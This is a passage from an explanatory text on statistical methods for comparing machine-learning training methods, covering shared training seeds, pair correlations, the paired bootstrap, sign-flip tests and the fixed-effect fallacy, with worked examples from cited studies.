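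Final success improved in all three pairs, by an average of 5.1 points, but this is weak evidence. A paired t-test gives a 95% interval from about −7 to +17 points (p = 0.20). An unpaired test gives a narrower interval because runs that did better in one arm tended to be paired with runs that did worse in the other. The correlation within pairs was about −0.8, but with only three pairs, a correlation at least that strong in either direction occurs by chance about 40% of the time.

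In a second experiment, the grader wrongly marked 10% of correct results as failures. Success over training differed by 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +3.3. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes a benefit of 3 points, which Sakib had set as the target.

### Less noisy rewards, noisier training

Reducing noise in the rewards does not always reduce noise in training. Training changes a model's weights according to the *gradient*, an estimate of the direction and size of the change that would raise the reward. Sakib gives an example in which sharing random events makes this estimate worse. A model chooses between two actions with equal probability, and only one is correct. It makes eight attempts, and the grader wrongly marks a correct action as a failure 10% of the time.

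If all eight attempts share the same random grading errors, the variance of the difference in reward between two attempts falls by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient rises 2.2-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. A shared error removes the reward from every correct attempt in the group, so the gradient is zero in 10% of groups and full size in the rest. When errors are independent, they usually affect only one or two attempts in a group, so the gradient varies less.

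Sakib shows that, for errors of this kind, sharing reduces the variance exactly when the average squared size of the gradient without errors is smaller than a measure of how differently the successful attempts would change the model. When all eight attempts in a group succeed, they deserve the same reward, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them. With separate errors, there is a 57% chance that the grader marks some but not all of them as failures, and training then penalises correct behaviour. With shared errors, this cannot happen because the grader marks all eight the same way.

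The condition held in the office experiment. Sakib measured gradients at eight checkpoints from two training runs, and sharing reduced the gradient variance at every checkpoint, by 21% to 30% with grading errors and by 40% to 63% with tool failures. Yet one of these runs was the seed that showed no improvement over training, so a less noisy gradient did not reliably produce faster learning. One possible reason is that the model learns nothing from a group when all eight attempts receive the same reward. With tool failures, this happened in more than half of the groups with shared schedules, compared with 13% of the groups with separate schedules.

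Sakib studied only one small model in one simulated office, and one of the runs had finished before the criteria were final. Hardware may also have affected the results. When Sakib repeated one run from the grading-error experiment on a different type of processor, its average success over training rose from 85.2% to 90.2%, a much larger change than the 0.3-point difference between the two designs.

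## Whether reusing a training seed makes two methods' results correlated

Researchers often train both methods with the same list of seeds and pair runs that share a seed, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Pairing reduces variance only if a seed that produces an unusually safe run of one method tends to do the same for the other. In one simulated economy, results with the same seed were strongly correlated. In image classification and robot control, even runs of the same method had almost uncorrelated results when they shared only part of their randomness.

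In the running example, the comparison would need 10 pairs if sharing a seed gave the two methods' true violation rates a correlation of 0.96, the highest correlation for inequality in the simulated economy. If the correlation were 0.02, as in the image classifiers, it would need 25 pairs, the same as without pairing. Starting both methods from the same pretrained model is usually a better basis for pairs than sharing a seed number.

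### Strong correlations in a simulated economy

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma used reinforcement learning to train a simulated government that taxes 100 households. In one of two otherwise almost identical arms, the government could also pay every household a basic income and learned how large to make it. Sharma trained both arms under three goals, with the same 22 seeds each time, and measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one household has everything.

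| Government's goal | Correlation between arms, GDP | Correlation between arms, wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With 22 pairs, the lowest of these correlations has a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.86, so pairing probably helped even in that case. For two other outcomes, income inequality and the ratio of taxes to GDP, the published intervals imply that pairing removed about 64% to 87% of the variance.

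When the government pursued both goals, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval from a reduction of 0.052 to a reduction of 0.027. Treating the runs as independent widens the interval to run from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, which is inconclusive.

Both intervals come from the same 44 runs in Sharma's experiment, and the "independent" analysis ignores which runs share a seed. The widths are still comparable, because the spread within each arm doesn't depend on whether the other arm uses the same seeds. An experiment with 44 different seeds would have an interval about as wide as the "independent" one, but its estimate would differ from 0.039. If 0.039 is the true reduction, such an experiment would still find a significant effect about one time in four.

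### Why the seed mattered in the economy

Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few kinds of tax policy and that the seed determines which one. Adding a basic income would then adjust the policy without changing its kind. In support, Sharma reports that the median gap in GDP between two governments with the same seed was only 6% to 15% of the typical variation across seeds. For wealth inequality, the gap was 53% to 67%.

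These figures don't test the explanation very well because they compare outcomes, not tax policies, so they mostly restate the high correlations. The figures for inequality also include the effect of the basic income. With both goals, the median gap between governments with the same seed was 0.0405, almost the same as the average effect of 0.039.

Alternatively, the governments may have had similar results because they faced similar economies. The seed controlled the simulation's starting conditions and random events as well as the randomness in learning. Sharma could separate these explanations by giving the economy and the learning algorithm their own seeds and sharing only one at a time. If most of the correlation came from the economy, it would be weak evidence about safety training, where a seed may control only the initial weights and the order of the data.

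### The cost of pairing when the correlation is zero

Sharma states that with zero correlation, paired evaluation is equivalent to independent evaluation "without loss of efficiency". This is true of the variance of the estimated difference, but a paired t-test has half as many degrees of freedom as an unpaired one, which widens the confidence interval. The interval is only about 3% wider with Sharma's 22 pairs, but 20% wider with five pairs and 55% wider with three.

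In the running example with five runs per arm, pairing on a seed that has no effect would lower power from about 20% to 16%. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds the break-even values given earlier, such as 0.31 with five pairs.

### How little it takes to change a training run

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained thousands of small image classifiers with separate seeds for the initial weights, the order of the data and the random changes to the training images. In one experiment, Jordan varied one seed and kept the other two fixed. If each source contributed its own share of the variance, fixing two seeds should have made the results much more consistent.

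In short training, fixing the data order and image alterations made results somewhat more consistent. After four passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when the initial weights, data order and image alterations all varied, and 0.38 when only the initial weights did. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.160 and 0.158 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Varying only the data order or only the image alterations also produced about as much spread as varying all three.

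These standard deviations show how strongly two runs are correlated if they share some of their randomness:

1. Let S be the sources that two runs share, here the data order and the image alterations. The total variance of accuracy is the average variance when S is fixed plus the variance of the average accuracy from one S to another.
2. Two runs with the same S but different initial weights have only the second part in common, so their covariance equals that part.
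3. Their correlation is therefore 1 minus the variance with S fixed, divided by the total variance.

Sharing the data order and alterations, two of the three sources of randomness, would remove about 26% of the variance after four passes but only about 2% after 64 passes (1 − (0.158/0.160)²). This assumes that the data order and alterations Jordan fixed were typical.

Jordan also trained pairs of networks with the same seeds but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 at the start. After 128 passes, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

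Replacing one safety method with another is usually a much larger change. A new penalty or a different kind of training example can alter many weights in the first update. After that, the two runs may be about as different as runs with different seeds, even though they began with the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

The image results are limited because the networks' true accuracy varied little between runs. Jordan estimated that after 64 passes, true accuracy on new images of the same kind had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Most of the spread in test scores came from which particular test images each network happened to get wrong, which left little variation in true accuracy for a shared seed to correlate. True accuracy varied more on unfamiliar images. Among 1,000 networks trained on photographs, its standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs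 and 0.257 points on sketches. Safety tests often use unusual inputs too, and Jordan did not measure whether a shared seed produces a correlation on such inputs.

### When small changes matter most

The timing of a change makes a large difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both with identical data and randomness. To see whether the two had reached the same kind of solution, they averaged the final weights in various proportions and checked whether the mixtures had a higher loss than the networks themselves, as mixtures of networks that have learned different solutions usually do.

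Changing a single weight at the start of training led the copies to different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large changes had any effect. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not improve the mixtures of the two, so the copies had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order. A wider, shallower network and a gentler start to training reduced the harm from early changes but did not eliminate it.

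These experiments measure whether two networks can be mixed, not whether their violation rates are correlated. Still, they suggest a better design than sharing a seed from the beginning. A researcher could train one run through the unstable early phase and then split it into two arms. Sharing the early phase also saves computation, but the comparison then covers only what the methods do after the split.

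### Same-seed correlations in deep reinforcement learning

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* measured the correlation directly for reinforcement learning agents, which can also diverge because they generate their own training data. The two agents in each pair used the same algorithm and had the same initial weights and the same first experiences, collected by acting at random, but differed in all later randomness. Across five robot control tasks, with ten pairs per task, the correlation between the agents' scores fluctuated around zero during training.

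Ten pairs are too few to measure a correlation precisely. If the true correlation were the same in all five tasks, a combined estimate of zero at one point in training would have a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.3. A strong effect of the initial weights is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a modest one. The paired runs also didn't share later random events, which two methods with the same seed might.

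Sharing a seed may not keep two methods' results correlated for long. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of DQN with a separate seed for each source of randomness. Two agents with the same seeds explore at the same moments and train on the same numbered entries in their memories of past play. But once their games differ, the same random numbers have different effects, because entry 5,000 holds a different event for each agent and an identical random action happens in a different situation.

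Nagarajan and colleagues then trained groups of five agents to play Breakout, letting one source of randomness vary in each group. They found that a single source could substantially affect performance. One source was the order of calculations on the graphics processor, which an ordinary seed does not control.

### A shared checkpoint is a stronger link

The jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues can be used to compare the effects of sharing a seed and sharing a pretrained model. For their main data recipe, the correlation across prompts was 0.985 between copies of one pretrained model, 0.844 between separate pretraining runs with the same seed and 0.814 between runs with different seeds. Reusing the seed therefore raised the correlation by 0.030, less than a fifth of the 0.171 increase from sharing a pretrained model.

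Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run. Neither kind of sharing measurably changed the correlation, which was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for models in the same experiment that shared neither.

These correlations measure whether two models fail on the same prompts. A power calculation instead needs the correlation between their violation rates across pairs, and the variance estimates from the same study are closer to that. As described earlier, they suggest that a shared pretrained model could account for up to about 63% of the between-run variance. At 63%, the pair correlation in the running example would be 0.63 × 16/25 = 0.40, and the number of pairs needed would fall to 15.

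This calculation assumes that each pair starts from a different pretrained model. If every run starts from the same one, pretraining luck doesn't vary between pairs, so it can't make the two methods' results correlated. It also adds nothing to the spread within each arm, so an unpaired comparison would need about 15 runs per arm, the same as a paired one. But the result would apply only to that pretrained model.

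Sellam and colleagues pair models that start from the same checkpoint. They recommend an unpaired analysis for methods that can't share one, such as two different network architectures. Their study of gender bias measured each model's bias as a correlation with real differences in employment. The original 25 models' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average from 0.423 to 0.261, and the paired analysis gave p = 0.001. The new scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping with the original ones.

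They also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning and compared them with the models that had received only the extra training. These groups shared no checkpoints, so the analysis was unpaired. The further reduction of 0.064 was not significant (p = 0.13). This effect was much smaller than in the first comparison, so the two p-values do not show how much pairing helped.

A shared checkpoint does not guarantee similar results either. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, starting every run of a given size from the same checkpoint. The standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was about 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. All of that variation arose after the checkpoint, so pairing on the checkpoint could not remove it.

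More pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally far less sensitive to small changes than untrained ones. But when they fine-tuned BERT models from three stages of pretraining, the most heavily pretrained version was the least stable on two of the five tasks. They saw a similar pattern in a larger language model trained on mathematics problems. So researchers can't assume a particular correlation between two arms' results just because both arms start from a good checkpoint.

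### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

A pilot experiment can measure the pair correlation directly. Suppose five pairs in the running example have these violation rates:

| Pair | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 14% | 11% |
| 5 | 19% | 14% |

1. Subtract each arm's average, 12% for A and 8% for B. Multiply the two deviations in each pair and add the products, which gives 54.
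2. Add the squared deviations within each arm. Here the total is 98 for both.
3. Divide 54 by √(98 × 98). The estimated correlation, r, is 0.55.
4. To find its uncertainty, convert it to Fisher's z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.62. For data that follow a bell curve, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.71 with five pairs.
5. The 95% interval for z is 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.71. Converting its ends back to correlations gives −0.64 to 0.96.

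The interval covers almost every possible value. Without the fifth pair, the estimate would fall from 0.55 to 0.03. Larger pilots are better, but the interval narrows slowly. The last column below uses the power formula to show how many pairs the full comparison might need:

| Pairs in the pilot | 95% interval if r = 0.55 | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.64 to 0.96 | 1 to 41 |
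| 10 | −0.12 to 0.88 | 4 to 28 |
| 20 | 0.14 to 0.80 | 5 to 21 |
| 50 | 0.32 to 0.72 | 7 to 17 |

A pilot large enough to be useful can use more runs than it saves. A researcher would need about 29 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of showing that a true correlation of 0.5 is above zero, while the whole comparison takes only 25 runs per arm without pairing.

Estimating the correlation from past experiments costs less than running new ones, if the past experiments used the same seeds or checkpoints in both arms. Researchers can average Fisher's z over several comparisons of similar methods if the true correlations are similar. They can also reuse pairs of runs that differ only by a tiny early change. If the two runs' violation rates are uncorrelated across such pairs, a shared seed is unlikely to produce a correlation between two different methods.

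Without such data, it is safest to choose the number of runs as if the correlation were zero. A study planned with 13 pairs on the assumption of a correlation of 0.5 would have only about half the runs it needs if the correlation were zero, and its power would be about 50% instead of 80%. Researchers can still use the same seeds in both arms, since this takes no extra computation and might help.

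## The paired bootstrap and other tests for a handful of pairs

The paired bootstrap is a common way to report the uncertainty of an average paired difference. It works well with 50 pairs but badly with three to five. Its 95% interval captures the true difference only 75% of the time with three pairs and about 85% with five. For so few pairs, a paired t interval is a better default. The sign-flip test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, but with fewer than six pairs its result can never be significant at the 5% level.

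### One interval for the difference

Researchers often draw a separate confidence interval for each method and check whether the two overlap. Patterson and colleagues warn that this check has low power, and they recommend a single interval for the difference within pairs. The five pilot pairs from the previous section show how much this matters:

| Pair | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
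| 1 | 6% | 9% | −3 |
| 2 | 9% | 4% | +5 |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | +10 |
| 4 | 14% | 11% | +3 |
| 5 | 19% | 14% | +5 |

The separate t intervals run from about 6% to 18% for A and from 2% to 14% for B. With this much spread, the intervals would overlap unless the two averages were more than 12 points apart. The paired t interval excludes zero once the average difference exceeds 5.8 points. The average difference here is 4 points, so it is not significant by either comparison.

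### The paired bootstrap step by step

The bootstrap imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the data at hand:

1. Calculate the difference within each pair.
2. Draw five differences at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. One draw might be pairs 3, 1, 5, 3 and 2, with differences of +10, −3, +5, +10 and +5.
3. Average them. This draw gives 5.4.
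4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 10,000.
5. Sort the averages. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The paired bootstrap resamples whole pairs, which preserves any random variation the two runs share. Resampling A's runs and B's runs separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

With five pairs there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, so a computer can list them all. The interval runs from +0.2 to +7.6 points. It excludes zero, so a researcher who relied on it would report that method B is safer.

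The paired bootstrap spread through machine translation research after Philipp Koehn described it in a 2004 paper on significance tests. Koehn paired two systems' translations of the same sentence, and a test set contains hundreds of sentences. Machine learning researchers now apply the method to three or five training seeds, where it is much less reliable.

### Why it fails with few pairs

With three pairs, the 95% interval is simply the range from the smallest difference to the largest:

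1. There are 3³ = 27 equally likely draws. One of them consists of the smallest difference three times, so the smallest possible average has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%.
2. This is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the smallest difference itself. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the largest.
3. The interval therefore misses the true difference only when all three observed differences are above it or all three are below it. If differences are symmetric around the truth, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%.

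For five pairs whose differences roughly follow a bell curve, the coverage follows from the t distribution:

1. The bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population, so it divides the squared deviations by 5 instead of 4. Its standard error is √(4/5) = 0.894 times the usual one.
2. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors from the average, which is 1.96 × 0.894 = 1.75 ordinary standard errors.
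3. With four degrees of freedom, a t statistic lies within ±1.75 only 84.6% of the time. Reaching 95% takes a multiplier of 2.776.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the same figure, a 7.7% chance of missing on each side, along with those for larger samples:

| Pairs | Chance of missing on each side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 90.4% |
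| 20 | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 94.0% |

According to Hesterberg, people think of the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, which is "backward".

If two methods are equal, a researcher who uses the percentile interval will report a difference in about 25% of comparisons with three pairs and 15% with five, because the interval is too narrow. Its apparent power is misleading for the same reason. In the running example with five pairs and a pair correlation of 0.5, it would exclude zero about 55% of the time, compared with 28% for a paired t-test.

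Hesterberg corrects the interval by using more extreme percentiles. For five pairs these are roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th, which widen the interval in the example to −1.8 to +9.0. But no bootstrap average can lie outside the range of the observed differences. If the differences are distributed symmetrically, even the full range misses the true mean difference with probability 2/2ⁿ for n pairs, which is 12.5% with four pairs and 6.25% with five. In that case, no choice of percentiles gives 95% coverage with fewer than six pairs.

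### The paired t interval and the bootstrap-t

The paired t interval avoids both causes of narrowness, because it divides by n − 1 and uses a larger multiplier for small samples. The five differences have a standard deviation of 4.7 points and a standard error of 2.1, so the interval is 4 ± 2.776 × 2.1, or −1.8 to +9.8 points.

This interval is exact only if the differences are normally distributed, and earlier sections described many results that are not. Pairing helps somewhat, because if both methods' results are equally skewed, much of the skew cancels in the difference. The skew remains if only one method has occasional disastrous runs.

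The *bootstrap-t* estimates the multipliers from the data instead of taking them from a table:

1. Draw five differences with replacement, as before. Calculate their average and standard error.
2. Subtract the original average, here 4, from the new one and divide by the new standard error. Call the result t*.
3. Repeat, and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*. In the example they are −1.94 and +3.27, where the t table has −2.776 and +2.776.
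4. Multiply the upper percentile by the original standard error and subtract the product from the average to get the lower end, 4 − 3.27 × 2.1 = −2.9. The lower percentile gives the upper end, 4 + 1.94 × 2.1 = +8.1.

In Hesterberg's simulations, the bootstrap-t had the best overall coverage of the intervals tested. For data from a strongly skewed distribution, it needed about 100 observations for the error rate on each side of the interval to come within 10% of its target. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval nearly 5,000. These sample sizes are all unrealistic for training runs, but the ranking of the methods is informative. However, with samples of up to 34 observations from the same distribution, the t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval.

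With three pairs, the bootstrap-t gives an interval that covers every possible value. Of the 27 equally likely draws, one repeats the smallest difference three times and another repeats the largest three times. These two draws have no spread, so t* is infinite. Each has a probability of 3.7%, which is enough to determine the percentiles that set the interval's limits.

### The sign-flip test

Another approach is to ask how surprising the differences would be if the two methods were interchangeable. In that case, swapping the labels A and B within a pair would be equally likely to produce the data, so each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The sign-flip test works as follows:

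1. List every way to assign a plus or minus sign to the sizes of the differences. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 ways.
2. Calculate the average for each.
3. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the example, the average is at least 4 points from zero in 6 of the 32 cases, so p = 0.19. The paired t-test gives p = 0.13.

*Multiple testing* (2026) recounts that Ronald Fisher proposed the test and applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. Darwin had 15 pairs, which gives 32,768 sign patterns. Checking them all is slow by hand but instant on a computer.

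*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) restates the proof that the test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the stated level for any number of pairs. It also gives the test's main limitation, which is that the two-sided p-value can't be smaller than 2/2ⁿ for n pairs. Reversing every sign produces an average of the same size, so at least two sign patterns are always as extreme as the real one. The minimum is 0.25 with three pairs, 0.125 with four, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. The study compared its conditions on eight subsets of the data, for which the minimum is 0.008.

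With six pairs, the test is significant only if all six differences have the same sign. In the running example with a pair correlation of 0.5, method B does better in 79% of pairs, so this happens about 24% of the time. A paired t-test with six pairs has about 35% power.

When there are too many sign patterns to list, researchers draw them at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 random draws and counts the observed result as one more, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. No finite number of draws could justify a p-value of zero. With few pairs, listing every pattern is better.

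The sign-flip test is valid as a test of averages only if the differences are distributed symmetrically, though they need not follow a bell curve. Suppose method B is 2 points safer than A in 95% of pairs and 38 points less safe in the other 5%. The two averages are equal, yet in 74% of experiments with six pairs, every pair will favour B and the test will give p = 0.031. The other methods would produce the same false positive.

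### Three seeds in practice

The tests can give conflicting results on real data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a DPO training pilot with three paired seeds and differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The paired t interval runs from −0.023 to +0.069, and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.25, the smallest possible with three pairs. A percentile bootstrap interval would run from 0.002 to 0.035 and exclude zero. The paper reasonably treats the pilot as inconclusive.

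*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes that researchers claim an improvement only if a BCa bootstrap interval is entirely above zero and the sign-flip test gives p < 0.05. A BCa interval adjusts the bootstrap percentiles for bias and skew. Du tried the rule on small image and text classifiers, using three paired seeds to compare each baseline with each modified version. The modified versions were expected to be about 0.5 to 2 points more accurate.

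Five of the six BCa intervals were entirely above zero. In three of them, the lower end equaled the difference Du reports for a single run, as one would expect if the interval started at the smallest difference. BCa intervals do not solve the small-sample problem, and Agarwal and colleagues found them less effective than ordinary percentile intervals with few runs.

The sign-flip p-values ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 (the values of 0.24 come from drawing signs at random), so the rule never allowed a claim. This was certain in advance, because with three seeds the exact p-value can't fall below 0.25, even for an improvement of 50 points, though Du presents it as useful caution about small improvements. The rule needs at least six seeds to detect any improvement, not five as Du expects for moderate ones.

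A paired t-test might have been more informative. In the text task with the larger modification, the interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20 points around an average of 1.03. If those endpoints were the smallest and largest of the three differences, the other was about 1.13, and a paired t-test gives p = 0.02. That is some evidence of an improvement, though three differences are too few to check the test's assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

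Du's check for false positives is also flawed, because it compared a model with an identical copy trained from the same seed. Two copies of the same run always agree, so every difference was exactly zero, and the check does not measure how often the rule would wrongly report a difference between two different but equally good methods.

### What to resample

A safety comparison usually has several levels, with episodes inside runs and often several tasks. Researchers have to decide which of these the bootstrap should redraw, and the choice determines what the interval is about:

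| What the bootstrap redraws | What the interval is about |
|---|---|
| Episodes only | These trained models, on new episodes |
| Pairs of runs | The two methods, on the same tasks |
| Pairs of runs, and the prompts that all runs share | The two methods, on new prompts of the same kind |
| Pairs of runs, and tasks | The two methods, on new tasks of the same kind |

To support a claim about methods, the bootstrap must first resample pairs of runs. It may then resample episodes within each chosen run, but resampling only episodes would be pseudoreplication.

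The second step is often unnecessary. If each pair has its own episodes, a run's measured violation rate already includes its test noise, and redrawing the episodes adds that noise again. In the running example with a pair correlation of 0.5 and separate episodes for every run, the difference within a pair has a variance of 25, of which 18 is test noise. With many pairs, the two-step bootstrap counts the 18 twice, which raises the variance to 43 and makes the standard error 31% too large. With five pairs, the standard error is about 23% too large with the second step and 11% too small without it, so including the step is more cautious.

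If every run uses the same prompts, however, an unusually easy set affects all the runs, and redrawing only the runs cannot reveal this. To support a claim about new prompts, the bootstrap has to redraw the prompts too, using the same selection for every run.

The bootstrap usually treats tasks as *strata*, groups that it keeps fixed. It draws runs separately within each task, so every simulated experiment has the original tasks and the original number of runs in each. In a paired design, it draws pairs within each task. Agarwal and colleagues recommend stratifying by task for benchmarks on which researchers train separate agents for each task. If one model performs all the tasks, as a language model does, the bootstrap should instead draw whole models, each with all its results.

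Pooling tasks makes the bootstrap more reliable with few runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 Atari games and checked how often intervals from smaller samples captured the average of all 200. For a single game, a 95% interval needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to its stated coverage, and for many games coverage was still too low with 30. For scores pooled across all the games, percentile intervals had good coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

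Bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow because the bootstrap divides by n instead of n − 1 within each task. Averaging over many tasks makes the pooled error follow a bell curve but doesn't correct this. For an average score, coverage stays at about 89% with three runs per task, however many tasks there are, and 94% with ten. Ten runs may not be enough on other benchmarks. In *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, bootstrap intervals that gave every environment equal weight reached their intended error rate only with more than 100 runs.

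Researchers can also resample the tasks, to estimate how a method would do on a different set of similar tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues did this for Atari games, the intervals became much wider, because the algorithms' scores varied greatly between games. The intervals for a safety method tested on five kinds of attack would widen too, since five is a small sample of the kinds it might face.

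### Fifty shared training seeds

One recent study has enough pairs for the percentile bootstrap to work. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two simulated worlds, one where the agent treats a patient and one where it controls traffic lights. In both, the rules change permanently after a hidden sequence of events. The new method has to work out the sequence, while a reference method is told how much of it has already happened.

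All the methods used the same 50 training seeds. To compare two methods, the researchers subtracted one method's result from the other's for each seed, averaged the 50 differences and computed a percentile interval from 50,000 resamples of the seeds. With 50 pairs, such an interval contains the true mean difference about 94% of the time if the differences have a bell-shaped distribution.

The new method's final score was 0.1 points below the reference method's in both worlds, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to +0.1 in the patient world and from −0.4 to +0.2 in the traffic world. The new method scored about 84 and 64 points in the two worlds, so these intervals rule out any large disadvantage. A comparison with three seeds could also have found no significant difference, but its interval would probably have been too wide to rule out much.

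The intervals apply to new training runs but not to new test episodes, because Corazza and colleagues tested every agent on the same 50 episodes. Pairing by seed is valid for all five methods, but it may reduce the variance less for the two that used neural networks. Those two first set aside a separate stream of random numbers for their initial weights, whereas the three simpler methods all derived their environments' random events from the seed in the same way.

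Corazza and colleagues used Wilson intervals instead of the bootstrap for the share of seeds that succeeded. In the medical task, all 50 runs of the new method learned to trigger the beneficial change in most episodes, which gives a Wilson interval from 92.9% to 100%. The bootstrap would have given 100% to 100%, because it only resamples the observed runs and none of them failed.

### Thirty tasks and five seeds

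In a study of security agents, the choice of unit of analysis changed the p-value by a factor of about a thousand. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether safety training makes models worse at authorised security work, such as finding a planted bug. They compared official models with versions that other developers had modified to refuse less. Each model attempted 30 tasks under five seeds, for a total of 150 attempts. The seeds controlled the attempts and not the training, so a model's 150 attempts all evaluate the same trained model.

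The study reports two paired tests for each of two sizes of the model Gemma 4. McNemar's test treats each combination of task and seed as a pair. The other test averages the difference over the five seeds of each task and then flips the signs of the 30 task averages:

| Model | Official version's successes | Modified version's successes | McNemar's test | Sign-flip test on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
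| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | p = 0.00003 | p = 0.032 |

The p-values differ so much because successes were concentrated in a few tasks. The official 26B model never succeeded, so no task can favour it. Tasks that neither version solved have a difference of zero, so flipping the sign changes nothing. The test gives a p-value of about 0.031 when exactly six tasks favour one side, so the 16 successes probably came from only six tasks, the fewest that can produce a significant result.

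A control experiment with eight ordinary coding tasks is an even clearer example. The modified 31B model succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts and the official one in none. McNemar's test on the individual attempts would give p = 0.00006, but the task-level test gives p = 0.25, the value expected when only three tasks differ and all three favor the same model. Three tasks can produce 15 successes only if the model solved each of them under all five seeds.

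Both tests are legitimate, but they support different claims. McNemar's test shows that the two models differ on these particular tasks, because luck in the individual attempts is very unlikely to explain the gap. The task-level test addresses whether the difference would extend to other tasks of the same kind, and for that question the 150 attempts at 30 tasks count as at most 30 observations. Neither test shows whether safety training in general has this effect. In the study's two other model families, Qwen and Llama, the official version succeeded more often than the modified one.

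## When a paired comparison misleads

A paired comparison can produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer. Pairing removes chance variation that the two arms share, but it does not correct for a biased judge, an unrepresentative test or missing runs, and none of these errors widens the interval. Training more seeds narrows the interval further, which makes the wrong answer look more convincing.

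### The same test for every run

If every run uses the same 100 test episodes and those episodes happen to suit method B, B will tend to look safer no matter how many pairs the researchers train.

The running example shows the size of the error. Suppose half of the within-run variance of 9 comes from which episodes are in the test, and half from chance within each episode. Suppose also that the episodes' difficulty for A correlates at 0.5 with their difficulty for B.

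1. The choice of episodes gives each method's rate a variance of 4.5. The variance it gives the gap between the methods is 2 × 4.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 4.5.
2. Training luck and chance within episodes give the difference in one pair a variance of 2 × (16 + 4.5) = 41, or 41/n for the average of n pairs.
3. If every pair uses the same episodes, the spread between pairs reveals only the 41/n. The true variance, for a claim about new episodes, is 41/n + 4.5.

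The last column below shows how often a paired t-test would report a difference between two methods that are equally safe over all possible episodes:

| Pairs | Standard error the test assumes | Standard error for new episodes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points | 9% |
| 25 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 30% |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 2.2 points | 57% |

### Fixed and random effects

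Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1960s. In a typical experiment on language, every participant reads the same few dozen words. The usual analysis treats the participants as a sample from a larger population (a *random effect*) but the words as the only ones of interest (a *fixed effect*). Herbert Clark (1973) called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because researchers wanted to draw conclusions about nouns in general, not about 30 particular nouns. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that false positives in extreme cases were at least ten times as common as intended.

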